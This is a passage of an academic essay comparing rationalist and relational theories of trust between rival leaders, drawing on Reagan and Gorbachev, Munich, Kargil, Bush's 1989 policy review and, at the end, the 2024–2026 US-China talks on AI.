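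In 1987 Gorbachev gave way on three points that had blocked a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). In February he stopped making a deal depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In June he accepted inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July he offered to give up the missiles in Asia as well as those in Europe. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December. It abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

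Gorbachev announced in February 1988 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. They began to withdraw that spring, and the last left a year later. In mid-1988 he proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits for officials and an independent judiciary. On 7 December 1988, he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The cuts included six tank divisions in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which the Soviet Union would have needed for an attack on Western Europe.

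The troop cuts surprised American intelligence. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) quotes the CIA's chief Soviet analyst, Douglas MacEachin, who told the Senate that anyone who had predicted them a week earlier would have seemed crazy. His analysts had struggled to get people to listen even to the idea that Gorbachev might cut 50,000 or 60,000 troops.

### What did American officials believe, and when?

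Yarhi-Milo and Bowen both traced American judgements through this period. The table puts their findings in order.

| Date | Meeting or Soviet action | American judgement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Geneva summit | Reagan sees no break with past Soviet behaviour |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit | Reagan is still uncertain the following spring |
| February to July 1987 | Concessions on INF | Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, gradually begin to revise their views |
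| December 1987 | Washington summit; INF Treaty | Intelligence agencies still think Soviet aims have not changed |
| February to June 1988 | Withdrawal from Afghanistan begins; Moscow summit | Reagan and Shultz conclude that Soviet aims have changed |
| December 1988 | Cut of 500,000 troops | President-elect George H. W. Bush remains doubtful |
| December 1989 | Malta summit | Bush begins to change his mind |

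The timing of the change in American views supports the rationalists. By the end of 1986 Reagan had spent many hours with Gorbachev at two summits. He had noticed a better attitude, but said he had no illusions about ultimate Soviet intentions. He began to change his mind about them in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted the American position on intermediate-range nuclear forces. The evidence that persuaded him and Shultz came in 1988, from Soviet actions that involved sacrifice. Shultz saw the withdrawal from Afghanistan as giving up the Brezhnev Doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the domestic reforms revolutionary by Soviet standards.

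A calculating observer could have moved from deep suspicion to trust in this way without any personal bond. Suppose he starts with t at 0.10 and believes that half of all hostile governments would make each concession. By Bayes' rule, one concession raises his trust only to 0.18, but four raise it to 0.64. This assumes that each concession is independent evidence. American intelligence agencies attributed most of the concessions to the same cause, Gorbachev's need to relieve a weak economy and slow the American military build-up. An analyst who accepts that explanation learns little more from four concessions than from one.

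Officials who saw the same Soviet concessions reached different conclusions, and the ones who knew Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, changed their minds most. Reagan repeatedly cited his private meetings with Gorbachev as a reason for believing him. In September 1987 Shevardnadze privately assured Shultz that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year, and Shultz believed him months before any soldier left. Reagan also gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to emigrate. When some of them received exit permits, Reagan took this as a sign of good faith, although Gorbachev gave up very little by letting them leave.

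Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence until November 1987, had much less contact with the Soviet leaders and never changed his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan showed that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. The difference between him and Reagan is good evidence for the relational side, because Yarhi-Milo finds that Reagan's views at the start of his second term were closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's. But Weinberger was still the more hawkish of the two, and he thought Gorbachev's commitment to communism mattered more than anything Gorbachev did, so more time with Gorbachev might not have changed his mind.

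The intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Even then, an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell warned that the Soviet Union and its allies might attack Western Europe without provocation. Unlike Weinberger, the agencies had an institutional reason to be slow, because the promised withdrawals took time to show up in their weapons counts.

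Bush is a harder case for the relational theory. He and Reagan met Gorbachev on the day of the troop announcement, and Gorbachev told Bush that he had no need to be suspicious. According to Bowen, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, understood the cuts as an attempt at reassurance but still doubted that Soviet aims had changed. They also feared that Gorbachev had angered his own military so much that hardliners might overthrow him and reverse his policies. A sincere concession could therefore make Gorbachev look like a less reliable partner. Bush then ordered a policy review and spent much of 1989 waiting.

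Bowen finds only "limited" support for the idea that personal contact explains how Americans read the troop cuts. He dates Bush's change of mind to the Malta summit in December 1989, which could support the relational side, but by then Bush had better evidence than a year before, regardless of what happened between him and Gorbachev there. The intelligence agencies had confirmed that Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, and the Berlin Wall had fallen without Soviet intervention.

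### Why did Gorbachev take the risk?

William Wohlforth, whom Bowen quotes, was struck that it took many Soviet gestures to reduce American doubts but only a few American ones to reduce Gorbachev's. The United States made no concessions comparable to Gorbachev's, so costly signals from Washington cannot easily explain why he came to trust Reagan.

Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification?* (2016) that the summits explain Gorbachev's major INF concessions. At Geneva, each leader promised not to seek military superiority. At Reykjavik, they nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept limits on SDI. Gorbachev was disappointed, but decided that Reagan himself wanted peace, even if hawks in Washington did not. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before. The concessions began four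 months after Reykjavik.

At Reykjavik Reagan gave up nothing, yet Gorbachev left with a higher opinion of him and then took larger risks. This order of events fits the relational theory much better than events on the American side do.

Wheeler and colleagues report one of the weaknesses in this evidence. Gorbachev's memoirs call an April 1987 meeting with Shultz a milestone, but at the time he complained to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, that Shultz had brought nothing new, and he accused the Americans of extortion. People who made peace tend to remember their early meetings warmly, and several of the best quotations about Reykjavik come from memoirs or later interviews. Chernyaev's diary is more reliable here because he wrote its entry about a turning point in international relations just after Geneva.

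Another difficulty is that Wheeler and colleagues treat willingness to accept vulnerability as the main sign of trust, so they use Gorbachev's concessions both as evidence that he trusted Reagan and as the outcome his trust explains. A leader with little trust can also make concessions if he has little to lose. Some scholars argue that the Soviet nuclear arsenal made an attack so unlikely that Gorbachev could give up missiles and tanks safely. If nuclear weapons reduced the loss from cooperating alone in the border example from 1 to 0.25, Gorbachev needed a t of only 0.2 instead of 0.5. Wheeler and colleagues reply that vulnerability depends on how leaders perceive it, and that many Soviet officers thought the concessions dangerous. That is true, but the officers' fears don't show that Gorbachev, who made the concessions, felt vulnerable himself.

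The weak Soviet economy may have left Gorbachev little choice but to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues accept that he could hardly have won domestic support for his policies if the country had been stronger. But they point out that his main rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have responded to the same weakness by continuing the confrontation. This is a good answer to the claim that any Soviet leader would have made the concessions. It does not show that the summits mattered, because Gorbachev differed from Grishin and Romanov before he met Reagan.

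A rationalist can also point out that American officials did not exploit Gorbachev's concessions, and that he might have learned from this. According to Abraham Sofaer, then Shultz's legal adviser, the Reagan administration chose not to undermine the Soviet system, not to let other disputes stop the arms talks, and not to gloat when Moscow gave way. Sofaer thought this restraint was the basis of Soviet trust in Reagan and Shultz. If he was right, Gorbachev acted as Kydd's theory predicts, taking a step, watching the response and then taking a larger one. Restraint after a concession is fairly weak evidence of trustworthiness, though, because a patient exploiter would also hold back and wait for more concessions.

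Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev clearly reached what Wheeler calls suspension, where leaders stop calculating. Reagan wrote that they had something very close to a friendship, but he liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and the INF Treaty had the strictest inspections of any arms agreement up to that time. Wheeler and colleagues answer that the inspections were meant to reassure sceptics in both governments, and that Gorbachev had to trust Reagan before he could let American inspectors into Soviet missile factories. They may be right, but then we cannot tell from the treaty whether the two leaders had reached suspension.

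Costly signals probably built most of the trust in Washington, while personal contact played a larger role in Moscow. Gorbachev had few concessions by which to judge Reagan, so he relied more on his impressions of the man. Reagan had both kinds of evidence, and he seems to have needed the concessions before he would rely on the friendship.

### Lahore and Kargil

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. According to Wheeler, their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, bonded over lunch in New York that September. In February 1999 Vajpayee crossed the border by bus to meet Sharif in Lahore. He visited the monument that commemorates the demand for a separate Pakistan, a significant gesture from the leader of a Hindu nationalist party. The two men signed a declaration promising to work harder to resolve their disputes, including Kashmir, and to reduce the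 risk of accidental nuclear war.

In May, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. The fighting lasted until July and killed more than 500 Indian soldiers and an uncertain number of Pakistanis. Sharif agreed to withdraw after meeting President Bill Clinton in Washington. In October, his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew him.

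In his exchange with Jervis and colleagues, Wheeler says Musharraf set out to destroy the peace process and had the power to veto it. He concludes that the trust between the two prime ministers was real, but that Sharif could not persuade his army to share it. Wheeler therefore separates trust in a leader's intentions from trust in his ability to keep his promises.

A sceptic would say that Vajpayee judged the wrong man. Suppose he was 95 per cent sure of Sharif's good intentions, but there was only an even chance that Sharif could restrain his generals. The probability that Pakistan would return India's cooperation was then below 48 per cent, which is too low for a benign state in the border example to cooperate. Certainty about Sharif's intentions would have raised it only to 50 per cent.

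It is also unclear whether Sharif was as trustworthy as the relational account requires. Musharraf later claimed that he had told Sharif about the operation, which Sharif denied. If Musharraf was telling the truth, Vajpayee had bonded with a man who was deceiving him. If Sharif was telling the truth, Vajpayee had judged him correctly, but this did not prevent the operation. The lunch and the bus journey are consistent with both versions, so they are not evidence for either.

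Indian troops normally left those heights in winter, which is enough to explain why nobody noticed the intruders sooner. The goodwill after Lahore may also have made India less watchful.

### Munich, Vienna and Ljubljana

Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938, when Germany was threatening to seize the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. After the first meeting, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he saw ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought he was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told his Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler and that Hitler would not break a promise to him. Britain and France agreed at Munich at the end of the month that Germany could have the Sudetenland, but Germany went on to occupy Prague in March 1939.

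Chamberlain's colleagues had better evidence in Hitler's record of sending troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexing Austria in March 1938. Yarhi-Milo shows that some ministers trusted this record more than Chamberlain's impressions. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had left a three-hour meeting with Hitler in November 1937 believing that Germany planned no immediate adventure. He changed his mind during the Sudetenland crisis, when he saw that Hitler was conceding nothing and dictating terms as though he had already won a war. Chamberlain called the change "a horrible blow".

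Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about Berlin when they met in Vienna in June 1961, and neither came to trust the other. Yet Kennedy said that they at least knew better afterwards where they both stood. Holmes and Wheeler take this to show that leaders can learn about each other's intentions without forming a bond. They also cite evidence that Khrushchev's dominance in Vienna encouraged him to send nuclear missiles to Cuba the following year. If so, he had misjudged Kennedy, who imposed a naval blockade and made him remove the missiles. But Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba and offset a large American lead in missiles, so it is hard to say how much the summit contributed to his decision.

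George W. Bush first met Vladimir Putin in June 2001 at a castle near Ljubljana, Slovenia. Putin told him about a cross from his mother that had survived a fire. Bush said afterwards that he had looked Putin in the eye and found him trustworthy, and that "I was able to get a sense of his soul". In the short run, Bush was not obviously wrong, since Putin supported the United States after the attacks of September 2001 and accepted American bases in Central Asia. But Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, while Bush was still president, and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, so people often cite his judgment as a plain error. Putin may have deceived Bush in Ljubljana, or his aims may have hardened later. In either case, Bush's impression was a poor guide to what Russia would do seven years later.

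### Does the relational theory predict these outcomes?

Wheeler and Holmes can explain all three meetings. Hitler was not acting out of fear, so he and Chamberlain could not bond over a shared problem. Kennedy and Khrushchev lacked a shared focus and a shared mood, two of the four conditions for a bond. Bush may have been deceived by fake bonding. But these explanations depend on facts that became clear only afterwards. Chamberlain went to Germany partly to find out what Hitler wanted, so a theory that predicts failure when the other leader is hostile could not have helped him.

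A larger problem is that almost any result can fit the theory. If two leaders meet and make peace, their bond explains the peace. If they meet and one country attacks, a general interfered or one leader was pretending. If they leave disliking each other, they formed a negative bond. The theory would be testable only if it predicted before a summit which of these outcomes to expect.

Munich and Ljubljana are also a problem for the simple rationalist theory, but in a different way. The theory correctly implies that Chamberlain and Bush should have learned little from conversation, but both men said they learned a great deal. Theories about personal impressions therefore better describe what these leaders did, even though rationalists offer them better advice.

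### Obama and Khamenei

Barack Obama began his presidency by trying to open talks with Iran. In March 2009 he addressed a recorded Persian new year message to Iran's leaders as well as its people. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, replied in a speech that if the United States changed its behaviour, Iran would change too. The two men exchanged private letters that year but never met. Relations soon worsened. Iran suppressed protests over its presidential election in June, and in September the United States, Britain and France revealed that it was secretly building a second uranium enrichment plant.

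That October, negotiators proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad, about three quarters of its stock, and later receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran backed away. In May 2010 it accepted a similar exchange in a deal with Brazil and Turkey, but by then its stock had grown, and Washington pressed ahead with new United Nations sanctions.

Stein, reviewing Wheeler's book for Jervis and colleagues, takes Wheeler to imply that Obama and Khamenei failed to develop trust because they never met. The case is weak evidence for this, because mistrust also explains why they did not meet. Er-Win Tan points out in a *Global Policy* review of the book that officials are reluctant to arrange talks with an enemy, since the enemy may see the offer as weakness and critics at home may call it appeasement. Khamenei had particular reason to refuse because he had built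 much of his authority on opposition to the United States.

Kydd's model offers another explanation. Iran would have had to give up most of its bargaining power before it received anything, and the two sides began with little trust. Even an Iranian government that wanted a settlement might have found that first step too large. The step was also too small to reassure many Americans, because Iran could have kept enriching uranium.

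Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers in 2015, although Obama and Khamenei had never met. US Secretary of State John Kerry said that not a sentence of it depended on trust. But he also spoke warmly of his Iranian counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and recalled that they had laughed and smiled at the end of every meeting, even after heated arguments. The agreement therefore did not require a bond between leaders. Goodwill may have helped the negotiators, but the negotiators did not ask either government to rely on it.

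### What can a few cases establish?

A single case can refute a sweeping claim. Munich shows that leaders do not reliably recognise a hostile counterpart in person, and the 2015 agreement shows that rivals can settle a nuclear dispute without their leaders meeting. Cases can also show how a process works, provided the documents date from the time. Chamberlain's letters show that his impressions of Hitler affected his judgement, because he said so in them before he knew the outcome.

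The historical cases are much less useful for judging how often something happens. Suppose meetings double the chance of a lasting settlement between rivals, from 20 per cent to 40. Seven randomly chosen pairs of leaders who met would still produce at most one settlement about one time in six. If meetings had no effect, this would happen a little more than half the time. One success in seven would therefore be weak evidence against meetings. Scholars also do not pick their cases at random. They write about Reagan and Gorbachev because the Cold War ended, and about Munich because a world war followed.

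Gorbachev may also be too unusual to generalise from. Global Policy's reviewer expects history to remember him as an anomaly, a leader willing to accept national humiliation and the loss of his own power. Leaders who have seen what happened to him may be less willing to take similar risks, even with a rival they like.

Scholars who study the successes can miss less famous cases in which reassurance failed. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million men, more than twice the cut Gorbachev announced in 1988. Four months earlier he had spent two days with President Eisenhower at Camp David. Bowen finds that American officials correctly understood the cut as a reassuring signal and knew that Khrushchev was taking a political risk by challenging his military. They still did not change their view of Soviet intentions, because they reasoned that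 a country with nuclear missiles needed fewer soldiers, so even a hostile Soviet Union might have made the cut. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit planned for that month in Paris collapsed.

The 1960 case had both a personal meeting and a very large concession but produced no lasting trust. A better test of either theory would begin with every summit and every major concession between rivals over several decades, including the many that led to nothing.

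## Can trust between two leaders bind their states and outlast them?

Most of the generals, intelligence analysts, legislators and voters in two rival states don't attend summits and have no reason to share any trust their leaders develop there. Yet they can block what the leaders agree to, and many will keep their posts after both leaders have left office. Scholars call the step from trust between leaders to trust between states the aggregation problem. Yarhi-Milo says Wheeler's book doesn't solve it, and in his reply, published by Jervis and colleagues, Wheeler calls a solution the "holy grail" of his field.

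Wheeler separates a leader's intent and integrity from his capacity to deliver what he has promised, and thinks Sharif lacked only the capacity at the time of Kargil.

### How a leader's trust could reach the state

The simplest way for a leader to bind the state is to overrule everyone else. Trump suspended military exercises with South Korea in 2018 without consulting South Korea, Japan or even the Pentagon. But American and South Korean forces later held smaller exercises, which North Korea took as evidence of bad faith. Officials can also press a leader to scale back a plan before he orders it. In the spring of 1989, George H. W. Bush's staff proposed cutting American troops in NATO by 25 per cent if the Soviet Union came down to the same level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were alarmed, and Bush settled for 10 per cent.

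A leader's trust might last longer if the leader changed what officials treat as evidence, since analysts usually outlast presidents. Reagan had little success with this. In *U.S. Policy and the Revolutions of 1989*, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research group that presses governments to release secret documents, describes a memo that the CIA's deputy director, Robert Gates, wrote for Reagan and his Cabinet just before the Washington summit of 1987. Gates predicted that Gorbachev's reforms would be a breathing space before Soviet military power grew further. Reagan's opinion of Gorbachev also had not made it safe for analysts to explore whether the Soviet Union might change politically. In 1988 MacEachin told the Senate that the CIA had never really studied whether pressure for political change was building there, and that he would not have published such a study because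 people would have called for his dismissal.

Officials may need to meet their counterparts. In the White House (1989) record of the Malta summit, Bush tells Gorbachev that Scowcroft had just had his best conversation ever with a Soviet official, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. The remark was a pleasantry at the start of a meeting, so it is weak evidence. But Akhromeyev was a former chief of the General Staff, and such contacts at least involve people who could otherwise obstruct an agreement.

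Agreements are the most durable way for leaders to bind their states. Gunmen killed Sadat in 1981 and Begin resigned in 1983, but the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel survived both. Stein notes that the two governments now work together on shared security problems. Sadat and Begin disliked each other, so the treaty has lasted more because of what each country gained from it than because of any bond between the two men.

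A signed commitment can bind a leader's successor even if the successor has doubts about it. *Beyond containment* (2013) gives an example from the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a forum in which East and West discussed security and human rights. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, pushed to settle a schedule of human rights meetings, including one in Moscow, before Reagan left office. Shultz's successor, James Baker, voiced reservations about the Moscow meeting, but the new administration could hardly reopen the schedule without causing a diplomatic incident. It therefore took part, though Baker stayed away from the opening of the first meeting, in Paris.

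Successors can also leave agreements. Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019. By then the treaty had outlasted the Soviet Union by more than 27 years, and leaving it did not bring back the missiles the two countries had destroyed.

The last route is public opinion. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush found that leaders become more popular in the countries they visit, which might make cooperation easier for their hosts. But a foreign leader's popularity can also make officials more suspicious of him. This happened in the American government in 1989, when Gorbachev was popular in Western Europe. Baker believed that Gorbachev was appealing past Western governments to their publics to split NATO.

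### The review of 1989

Reagan's trust in Gorbachev should have passed easily to Bush when he took office in January 1989. Bush had been Reagan's vice-president for eight years, had already met Gorbachev, and had told him in December 1988 that he wanted to build on what Reagan had accomplished. Gorbachev was still in power, and the inauguration did not change the evidence about him. If the American government held a single estimate of his intentions, as a state does in Kydd's model, Bush should have inherited that estimate unchanged.

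Instead, Bush started again, keeping almost none of Reagan's foreign policy advisers. Scowcroft and the new defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had worked for President Ford in the 1970s, when détente with Moscow became a political liability. Scowcroft thought Gorbachev potentially more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders, because their aggression had at least kept the West alert.

On 15 February Bush ordered a review of relations with the Soviet Union in the White House's *National Security Review 3* (1989). He asked whether to take seriously Gorbachev's claim to be changing the basis of Soviet policy. He also asked, "Would such an effort survive Gorbachev?" Officials had a month to answer. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, holdovers from the Reagan administration wrote a vague paper that disappointed Scowcroft, so he had his own staff start on a new directive.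 Bush signed it in September.

| What Reagan left | What became of it in 1989 |
|---|---|
| The INF Treaty | It stayed in force |
| The schedule of human rights meetings | Bush's officials kept to it, with less enthusiasm |
| Jack Matlock as ambassador in Moscow | He stayed, but Washington did not share his confidence in Gorbachev |
| The goal of abolishing nuclear weapons | Bush dropped it |
| Confidence in Gorbachev's intentions | Gorbachev had to earn it again |

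Confidence was lost even though the treaty and the schedule survived. In May Gorbachev told Baker that he would withdraw 500 tactical nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe, and offered to remove the rest of his tactical missiles there by 1991. Baker considered the offer one-sided. The September directive made better relations conditional on less threatening Soviet forces, democratic reform and self-determination for Eastern Europe. Blanton argues that Gorbachev had met all the main conditions while Bush's staff were still drafting them. This is a little generous, because promising self-determination did not yet prove that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks. But Gorbachev was certainly making further concessions to earn some of the confidence he had already won from Reagan.

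Gorbachev's trust in Reagan did not pass to Bush either. After the Washington summit, Gorbachev had told the Politburo how much "the human factor" mattered in international politics, a lesson that might have applied to any American president. Yet in April 1989 he complained to Margaret Thatcher that the White House wanted to undermine interest in his reforms, and in June he told West German chancellor Helmut Kohl that Washington had a secret group working to discredit him. Condoleezza Rice did lead a secret group, but its job was to watch for signs that he might fall from power.

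Bush changed course in July after visiting Poland and Hungary, and on the flight home from Europe he wrote to Gorbachev to propose a meeting. He acted out of urgency rather than trust, writing later that events in Eastern Europe were moving so fast that putting off a meeting had become dangerous. That autumn the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall, and Soviet troops did not intervene. For Baker, this "proved that they were telling us the truth". A Soviet leadership that wanted above all to keep its empire would have used force, so Baker was reading a costly signal much as Kydd would expect. The two days Baker had spent in Wyoming that September with the Soviet foreign minister, Shevardnadze, may also have helped convince him.

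The Malta summit came only in December, and scholars disagree about what it added. The National Security Archive (2009) says that Bush arrived determined to avoid arms control, but realised from talking to Gorbachev that the Soviet leader was offering an arms race in reverse. Gorbachev had been making that offer for a year. If the Archive is right, meeting him helped Bush understand a signal he had previously discounted, as Wheeler's theory predicts.

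Shifrinson, in *The Malta Summit and US-Soviet Relations*, compared the American and Soviet transcripts and found Bush and Gorbachev bargaining. The Soviet Union was growing weaker, so Gorbachev wanted a deal soon, while Bush could expect better terms if he waited. This would explain Bush's caution throughout 1989 without appealing to trust. It accounts well for his incentives, but perhaps not for his advisers' motives. Blanton and Savranskaya (2016) observe in *The Last Superpower Summits* that Scowcroft and Gates did not think in 1989 that the Soviet Union was declining.

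### Does the type belong to the leader or the state?

Bush's question about whether reform would survive Gorbachev applies as much to trust based on calculation as to trust based on personal bonds. If a state's benign preferences are really those of its leader, a new leader returns t to its starting value.

Let s be the probability that the type belongs to the state and therefore survives a change of leader. If trust was t₀ before any signals and has since risen to t₁, then after the change it should be

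s·t₁ + (1 − s)·t₀.

In the earlier example, four concessions raised a suspicious observer's trust in Gorbachev from 0.10 to 0.64. If this observer thinks the type is equally likely to belong to the leader or to the state, his trust in an unknown successor should fall to 0.37. He needs trust of at least 1/2 to remain willing to cooperate, so he must put s, the probability that the type belongs to the state, at about 0.74 or higher.

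American officials disagreed over whether Gorbachev's reforms would outlast him. Gates expected Gorbachev to fall and thought the United States should wait to deal with his successor. Matlock argued in a cable of February 1989 that the Soviet Union had in effect declared its system bankrupt and that there was no going back. He thought necessity drove the reforms, so a different leader would have to continue them.

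An explanation that gives reason to expect good behaviour to last also makes that behaviour poor evidence of good intentions. If a failing economy would force any Soviet leader to cut the army, the cuts are no evidence of his intentions, so Matlock had given Washington a reason to deal with Moscow but little reason to trust it. If Gorbachev instead made the cuts out of conviction, they are strong evidence of his intentions but little guide to what his successor would do.

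A leader can make concessions that limit what any successor can do. A new Soviet leader could have quickly repudiated Gorbachev's speeches, but he would have needed years to rebuild scrapped missiles or move tank divisions back into East Germany. When Bush ordered a defence review, he warned officials not to assume that any reduction in the Soviet danger was irreversible. A government that worries about succession should therefore value a concession partly by how long it would take to undo.

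Expected changes of leader also affect how large a first step should be. Suppose there is a probability r that either side will replace its leader between the two rounds of Kydd's game, and that this resets trust. When t is below 1/2, there is then no cooperation in the second round, so the expected reward for cooperating in the first falls from 2t to 2t(1 − r) for both types. The workable range becomes

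2t(1 − r) ≤ α ≤ 2t(1 − r)/(1 − 2t).

At t = 1/3, the range was 2/3 to 2. An even chance of a change of leader halves it, to between 1/3 and 1. A country with an election coming can still reassure its rival, but either the first step has to be smaller or the two sides have to reach the main step sooner.

Foreigners seem to consider who might govern a state next. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* reports a study by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who find that public polarization in the United States lowers foreign trust in the country whichever party is in power. A change of government therefore may not restore that trust, even when foreigners prefer the new government.

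### Governments that are readier to trust

When Bush succeeded Reagan in 1989, Gorbachev's record stayed the same, but new people had to judge it. Brian Rathbun's work on generalized trust suggests why they might have judged it differently from their predecessors.

Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, contrasts generalized trust, the expectation that others will return cooperation whoever they are, with "strategic trust", which is close to what Kydd means by trust. Generalized trust is a personal trait, so two people in the same situation can have different amounts. Psychologists have measured it by asking people how they expect others to behave before they play a game. Those who expect cooperation cooperate more, even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and for a time they forgive some defections. Those who expect defection sometimes defect even when mutual cooperation would be better for everyone,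 as some of Yoder and Haynes's players did.

Rathbun applies this to American debates over the League of Nations and the United Nations. Members of such bodies promise to help each other in future crises that nobody can yet describe, so they cannot know whether keeping the promise will be in their partners' interest. He argues that only American leaders who expected good faith from others were willing to accept such obligations. The concessions these leaders had to make to less trusting colleagues shaped both organisations.

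In *Trust in International Cooperation*, Rathbun also connects this disposition to party, arguing that the Democratic Party gave more support to genuinely multilateral institutions and that the difference between the parties is growing. Recent survey evidence supports only part of this argument. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that people who think most others can be trusted are more favourable to international cooperation, after controlling for age, education, gender and ideology. But it found no significant difference in social trust between Democrats and Republicans; 57 per cent of Democrats said most people can be trusted. Party leaders may differ more than their voters do, and trusting most people is not the same as trusting foreign governments.

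If Rathbun is right about leaders, a rival's record can stop being enough to secure cooperation when a less trusting government takes over. Suppose an outgoing president started with t at 0.4 and his successor starts at 0.1. Both have seen the rival make two concessions, and both think half of all hostile states would have made each one. The outgoing president's trust is now 0.73 and his successor's is 0.31. Although the rival has done nothing wrong, it would have to make two more such concessions before the new president was willing to cooperate.

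This resembles what happened to Gorbachev, but generalized trust may not be the reason. Reagan and Bush belonged to the same party, and Scowcroft was suspicious of Moscow in particular. Rathbun says that people who trust others in general can still distrust a specific rival. Rathbun's account may fit Reagan better. Reagan was hostile to communism, but he recalled feeling that he could break down mistrust if he could get a Soviet leader alone in a room.

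A trusting government that expects a suspicious successor has reason to build safeguards into an agreement that it does not want for itself, such as inspections or a right to withdraw. These safeguards would count as signs of distrust on the hedging test, but they may help the agreement last because the next government can keep it without trusting the rival state.

### Complements or rivals?

The best argument that the rationalist and relational theories are complements comes from the problem of aggregation, which is how trust between leaders becomes trust between states. A bond directly affects only the people who meet, but if it makes a leader more willing to take a risky step, that step is a costly signal that everyone else can see. It can then persuade officials who have never met the other side.

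Kydd's formula shows how this could work. At t = 1/4, a benign state will not take a first step with stakes above 1. If a meeting raises each leader's t to 1/3, the limit rises to 2. A withdrawal with stakes of 1.5, which was too dangerous before the meeting, is then acceptable and still large enough to deter a hostile state from faking it. A bond could also make the leader who receives a concession less inclined to assume that an enemy would have made the same one. Wheeler accepts that bonding and calculation can coexist, and Stein thinks that several routes to agreement often reinforce one another.

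However, in this version the meeting works by changing t, which a rationalist can accept without giving anything up. The theories conflict when Wheeler makes the stronger claims that leaders must bond before they can read signals accurately and that a true bond ends calculation. They then disagree about what causes what, which evidence could in principle settle.

The Archive's reading of Malta suggests one test, which is to look for leaders who changed their view of an old concession after a meeting at which the other side offered nothing new. Malta itself is an imperfect example because the fall of the Berlin Wall three weeks earlier could also have changed a leader's view.

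Another test would be to compare the leader with officials who missed the meeting but saw a full recording of it. The officials should change their minds nearly as much as the leader did if the meeting worked by conveying information, and much less if it worked by creating a bond.

Succession could also help distinguish between the theories, if only the receiving leader changes. A new president does not inherit his predecessor's friendship with a rival, even if he can read everything his predecessor knew. The loss of confidence in 1989 therefore counts against any model in which a state has a single memory and a single estimate of its rival. It does not show that a personal bond had sustained that confidence, because Bush's advisers were also more suspicious to begin with. A better test would be a successor who shared his predecessor's general outlook but had never met the rival leader.

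Such cases are rare in history but easy to create in a laboratory. Researchers could have some pairs talk in person before playing Yoder and Haynes's game, and vary the first-round stakes as before. If the theories are complements, conversation should help most when the stakes are also large enough to make cooperation informative. They could then replace one player in each pair after the first round and show the newcomer the complete record of moves and conversation. If trust fell even though the newcomer had the same initial expectations as the original player, the lost trust would have depended on something the record could not convey.

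## What kind of trust are the US-China AI talks building?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. The meetings gave them repeated chances to form the kind of bond that Wheeler describes. Their governments also set up talks in which each could, in principle, take a step that a hostile rival would refuse to take. It is too early to judge either kind of trust with much confidence, because governments keep the private records of such meetings closed for years, and these two have published few details of what they agreed.

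### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting was mostly about "setting up the table" and led to no concrete cooperation. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their officials held no more talks on AI before Biden left office. The gap lasted more than two years, which *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called remarkable for the world's two leading AI powers.

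Trump and Xi revived the idea of AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Other parts of the American government were less friendly. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of the visit, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. It also reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Kratsios later met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 gathering in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

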